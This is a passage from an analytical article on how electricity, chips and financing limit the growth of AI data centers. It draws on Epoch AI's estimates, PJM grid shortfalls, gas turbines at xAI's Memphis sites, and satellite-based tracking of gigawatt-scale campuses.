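Gas and solar would thus provide 100 GW only if AI companies took nearly all of the new supply. The case therefore depends on AI companies outbidding other buyers or on demand response, in which data centers use less power when the grid is near its peak. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited in the newsletter, found that US grids could take on 76 GW of new load if that load cut its annual use by 0.25%, through partial cuts spread over about 85 hours a year. A cut of 1% would make room for 126 GW. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but Epoch worried that the estimate might be too optimistic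 because nobody has tried demand response at close to this scale.

They concluded that power shortages would delay construction by months, not years. They also noted that chips cost about ten times as much as power in current frontier data centers, so developers could pay triple for electricity and still spend far more on chips.

### A grid that is already short

One test of this argument is PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. Through auctions, it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM (2026) announced in July that it was 6,831 MW short of its requirement for the year starting in June 2028, a gap of about 4%. It had also fallen short in the previous auction, for the first time ever, and blamed that shortfall on data center demand and supply chain problems. PJM stressed that a shortfall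 reduces reserves and increases risk but doesn't make blackouts certain. Still, a new 5 GW campus without its own generation would widen the gap by almost three-quarters.

Higher prices have not yet brought much new supply. Of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, only 525 MW came from new or upgraded plants, down from 2,668 MW two auctions earlier. The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and Power Magazine reported that it would have been about $555 without the cap. PJM's chief operating officer said the cap exists because developers might not be able to build in time to benefit from a higher price. Late transmission projects also reduced the power PJM can count on bringing into several areas, including Dominion's, the region Epoch based its campus estimate on.

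Some of the delay has more to do with contracts. Over 55 GW of generation has cleared PJM's connection queue, but its owners lack transmission and firm commitments from data centers, according to *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas heads a power producers' group, so this is the sellers' view, but it fits the newsletter's remark that AI companies have so far spent cautiously on power. In August PJM asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to cover its capacity shortfall. Data center demand in the region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

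PJM also proposes to make demand response mandatory for large users, who could lose power during shortages, according to Aton (2026) in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. PJM would first cut off new data centers of 50 MW or more unless they bring their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. In return, they could connect sooner.

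*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator that modeled a worst case for 2030, with supply failures on more than 13 days a year. If data centers absorbed all the resulting power cuts and each lasted six and a half hours, the total would be about 85 hours, the same as in the study by Norris and colleagues. Developers could probably resume a training run after each cut, since they already restart runs after chip failures.

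In PJM, "months, not years" seems right for a developer who accepts interruptions or brings its own power plant, but one who wants firm power from the grid may well wait years. Other regions may have more spare power.

### Gas turbines at Memphis and Abilene

Several developers have chosen to generate power on site. OpenAI's campus in Abilene runs partly on gas turbines, which its builder, Crusoe, regards as a stopgap until the grid can supply the campus. By June 2024, Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, had at least 16 turbines with 105 MW of capacity at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, without air permits, according to a letter to Musk from Congressman Frank Pallone (2026). The turbines made the site the county's third-largest source of air pollution.

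For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis attributed the choice to opposition in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have wanted faster approval. The first 27 turbines could generate up to 495 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reported that state regulators had counted 69 by July 2026, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. If the others are of similar size, all 69 could generate almost 1.3 GW. That would be enough for the whole data center, whose 946 MW of IT power implies a peak facility power of 1.1 to 1.3 GW.

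The turbines let xAI build as quickly as Epoch AI expected. SemiAnalysis found that xAI built in six months what took the builders of Abilene 15 months. But the turbines also expose people nearby to pollution, and the nearest homes are half a mile away. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports allegations of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Those figures cover more turbines, which would explain most of the difference. Earthjustice represents opponents of the plant in court, and its figures are for what the turbines could emit, not measurements.

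The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A full year at that rate would cost $45 million, about 0.1% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch estimates for the data center. The NAACP also wants a court order to switch off the turbines, which would hurt the company far more. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case on October 30. The court has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

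SpaceXAI has agreed with Mississippi regulators to remove all 69 turbines by July 2027 and is building a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant under a Clean Air Act permit. As recently as October 2025, Epoch knew of no AI data center that planned more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now expect SpaceX to build about 10 GW of data centers by the end of 2027, partly because they found enough gas equipment for sale. If they are right, local opposition and air permits may delay the company more than a shortage of turbines would.

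### Chips and finance

In 2024 Epoch considered power the tightest limit on AI, but by the end of 2025 its writers doubted that power would slow AI much. The facts had changed less than Epoch's emphasis. Epoch had already written in 2024 that power might be easier to expand than chip production, since the US had added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year in the 2000s. Its 2025 newsletter considered how much power developers could get if they paid extra and bypassed the grid, instead of relying on outside forecasts of supply.

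The supply of chips now looks at least as tight as the supply of power. In 2024 Epoch expected that chipmakers could supply enough for a training run of 9e29 FLOP in 2030, several times the projected size, with advanced packaging and high-speed memory as the main bottlenecks. In May 2026 Epoch reported that AI computing was in tight supply and that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. That increase could reflect a shortage of chips or of power, because a rented chip also needs a powered building.

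The largest developers have so far grown partly by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

Financing seems likely to become a limit later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. Epoch concluded in August 2026 that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, most of the loans depend on promises by the chip suppliers, Google and Broadcom, to cover part of the losses if the tenants stop paying. Investors who lent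 without Broadcom's backing wanted 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, though they also rank lower for repayment.

Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Once the leading developers have most of the world's AI chips, this spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to grow fourfold a year. Epoch thought that was possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

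## The gigawatt data centers built since 2024

Companies tend to announce a data center's planned size, but few publish how much power it can draw today. Epoch estimates that power from the outside in its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database that by early December 2026 covered 99 AI data centers, mostly in the United States.

### Counting fans and chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers count the cooling units on satellite images, measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate:

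IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit works out to 212 MW.

Epoch trusts a second method more, but it needs chip counts, which companies seldom disclose:

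IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

IT power is the power of the AI servers multiplied by 1.14, to cover networking and other equipment. SpaceX reported in a stock market filing that its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean the power of the servers, which gives an IT power of 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW. By June 2026 the servers had reached about 830 MW, or 946 MW of IT power.

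Air quality permits list a site's backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though less reliably at the largest sites. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. There is better evidence for some sites, such as Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, where some of the chips sit in weatherproof tents. Infrared drone video from August 2026 showed warm roof vents on four of six tents. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the adjacent power plant was running, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026).

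Epoch's estimates of IT power are usually right to within a factor of 1.4, and it expects 80% of its dates to fall within six months of the actual ones. Where Epoch could check its cooling model against another source, the results were 77% to 118% of the reference value, but this test was somewhat lenient because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. The model can also be far off if researchers misidentify the equipment. It once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

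The model doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings, which have no visible cooling fans outside. New Carlisle in Indiana, a site with these buildings, has held the power record for much of the time since mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies instead on permits, construction progress and a remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there.

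### The record for a single site

| Date | Largest data center | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| By early December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

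All of these figures are capacities. Epoch AI fitted its trend to the first six, and the last two are more recent. In that trend, the record capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. New Carlisle's October figure is partly a guess, because the latest high-resolution image of the site dates from June and Epoch AI added several months to the date the roof was finished to allow for unfinished cooling. Epoch AI's newest figure for Colossus 2 is about 12% below the trend. At around the same time, the site connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026).

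The sites due in 2028 are much further below the trend. Growth of 2.3-fold a year from 946 MW would give about 4,600 MW in May 2028, when Epoch AI expects the largest site it tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW. The two other sites that would set records that year are also at about half the trend. When Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change after the last measured point, the best fit was 2.3-fold a year up to that point and 1.5-fold afterwards.

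Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, mainly because the trend has only six points, two of which are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier record. The researchers also refitted the line 10,000 times, each time randomly shifting the dates and power figures within their likely errors. Most of the growth rates were between 1.5 and 2.9, and at the lower rates all the future sites would be on trend.

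The projections for 2028 are even less certain. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach 1,632 MW in 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) gave 2,064 MW in late 2029. The database also omits planned sites until construction starts, so a fast builder could break ground in 2027 and still set a record in 2028, although Epoch AI believes it has found most of the future record holders.

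The record for power at a single site could also grow more slowly while total construction speeds up. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction across several sites and had raised its plan for 2027 to about 13 GW, of which they had already identified more than 9 GW.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the 40% that EPRI found for widely used AI chips.

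### Five sites forecast to pass 1 GW

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five data centers would probably pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The table converts their latest IT power to facility power, using a PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, Epoch's estimate of 147 MW per building for Abilene, and a PUE range of 1.2 to 1.4 for the other three.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power | Facility power | Passed 1 GW |
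|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March, 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW | June, 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76–0.89 GW | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW | No, due in 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | November, 4 months late |

Only two of the five had reached a gigawatt by the end of July, and a third probably has since. Abilene's date is an estimate, because Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) assumes those two opened on November 1, based on how long an earlier building took.

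Prometheus had 471 MW of IT power in August. The 676 MW figure for it depends on gas plants that Epoch AI expected to be fully running by the end of November. On Epoch AI's schedule for the remaining buildings, Prometheus should pass 1 GW in January 2027 with a PUE of 1.4, or in July 2027 with a PUE of 1.2, which would be 8 to 14 months late. Fayetteville, in Georgia, was a borderline case in the original forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) projects no further growth there, although two more buildings are going up for a tenant that Epoch AI could not identify.

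All five sites were late, by two to four months. Each delay is smaller than Epoch's usual error on dates, so one alone would be weak evidence of a problem with the forecast. But five delays and no early finishes suggest that the forecast was too optimistic.

It was still closer than some company claims. In January 2026 Musk announced Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt AI site, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch had found only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images. Epoch now estimates that the site's IT power that month was 239 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by someone who had worked on Epoch's hub, proposes also using such images to monitor future international agreements on AI.

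### Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate

Fairwater Wisconsin, the campus that Epoch compared with Los Angeles, has one building in operation, with 369 MW of IT power. It opened in April 2026, a month later than Epoch had forecast. In November 2025 Epoch expected the whole campus to be running by September 2027, but Microsoft has since replaced part of the plan with a new nine-building design. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now forecasts a second building in February 2027 and the other nine in May 2028. The May date assumes two years of construction from when crews were leveling the ground.

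Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has a wider gap between plans and operating capacity. Stewart and Cottier (2026), in *OpenAI Stargate*, counted seven US sites with a planned total of more than 9 GW of facility power by 2029. In April 2026 only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. With Abilene complete, operating capacity is about 1.2 GW, roughly an eighth of the plan.

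Epoch AI found active development at the other six sites and expected five of them to be finished in late 2028. The largest are in Doña Ana County, New Mexico (2.2 GW), and Shackelford County, Texas (2 GW). Developers don't report these capacities consistently. The Shackelford County developer reports 1.4 GW, which covers only IT power, so Epoch added about 40% for cooling in the Texas heat. Plans can also change late. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

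### Build times and costs

The three sites that passed 1 GW took about 15 months (Colossus 2), 25 months (New Carlisle) and 29 months (Abilene) to get there from the first land clearing. Colossus 2 had a head start because it began with an existing building. Prometheus will have taken almost five years, but Meta put it together from tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings spread across a business park. In 2025 Epoch AI expected gigawatt sites to take 1 to 3.6 years.

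Epoch AI estimates costs at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. That comes to $39.3 billion for New Carlisle, $31.2 billion for Abilene and $85.7 billion for the finished Fairwater Wisconsin campus. Since these figures are power estimates multiplied by a constant, they are weak evidence of what each company paid.

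Epoch's estimate of the cost per gigawatt has barely changed since November 2025. Its figure then, $44 billion, looks higher than the current one because it was per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 to convert it to IT power gives $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, both estimates come to about $30 billion.

### A training run on Colossus 2

Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip with 8-bit numbers, 1.979e15 operations per second. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 of them. If a training run used the whole site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilization, its size would be:

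1,475,000 × 1.979e15 × 8,640,000 × 0.30 ≈ 7.6e27 FLOP

This is 19 times the computation used for Grok 3. It is also slightly more than the roughly 7e27 FLOP that about fourfold yearly growth implies for early 2027, which is around when such a run would finish if it started now. So the largest data center in the world could support a training run that keeps up with the trend, but only just. At 20% utilization the run would reach 5e27 FLOP, and with 16-bit numbers only 3.8e27. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that keeping up with the trend in late 2027 would require around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which no site has yet.

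The example also assumes that one developer has the whole site. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and if one of them had half the chips, it would be limited to 3.8e27 FLOP in the same time. OpenAI and Microsoft probably share the Fairwater sites. Developers also need chips for work other than training, and Epoch AI often can't tell how much of a site each company uses. A developer could combine several campuses, but according to Epoch AI, this was still uncommon in mid-2026, and nobody had demonstrated it for a run of the largest size.

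Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power when a company doesn't disclose its chips. In November 2026 Epoch revised the mix of chips it assumed for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The change cut the site's estimated computing capacity by 45% but its estimated power by only 1%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The figure for Colossus 2 should be more reliable than most because SpaceX has disclosed many of the chips there.

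### Totals for the US and the world

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. EPRI and Epoch put US AI capacity at only 5 GW in their August 2025 report, and in 2024 Epoch forecast that it would be 30 GW in 2030. All three figures are for peak facility power, so the difference doesn't come from confusing peak with average use.

The figures differ in what they cover. The worldwide estimate is the rated power of every chip sold since 2022, multiplied by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other equipment. It includes chips outside the US and chips not yet installed. The table adjusts for these differences one at a time to get a figure comparable with the 5 GW.

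| Adjustment | Peak facility power |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 | 30 GW |
| US only, if it has two-thirds of the total | 20 GW |
| Three months' delay between sale and installation | 17 GW |
| Six months earlier, in mid-2025 | 12 GW |
| Overhead multiplier of 2.26 instead of 2.5 | 11 GW |

The two-thirds share is an assumption, as Epoch AI says only that the US hosts the bulk of AI data center capacity. For the time adjustments, total AI power is assumed to double each year. The multiplier of 2.26 is the hub's factor of 1.74 for servers and networks multiplied by a PUE of 1.3.

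Differences in method and date explain most of the gap between 30 GW and 5 GW, but the adjusted figure is still about twice EPRI's. If the US had only half the chips, the adjusted figure would be 8 GW. The 5 GW figure was probably too low for mid-2025. The US sites in Epoch AI's dataset totaled about 3.4 GW of IT power at that time, or 4 to 5 GW of facility power, and the dataset omits many smaller data centers. By the end of the year, the total had reached 5.7 GW of IT power, or 7 to 8 GW of facility power.

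Differences in method explain less of the contrast with the 2024 forecast. Even after the first two adjustments, the US had around 17 GW at the end of 2025, more than half of what Epoch had expected for 2030. The hub offers a rough check on the current total. Its 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI says such sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity, which would be 12 to 16 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it covers the same share of power, worldwide facility power is about 44 GW, and a two-thirds US share would be roughly 30 GW. But the coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which would put the US figure between 17 and 45 GW.
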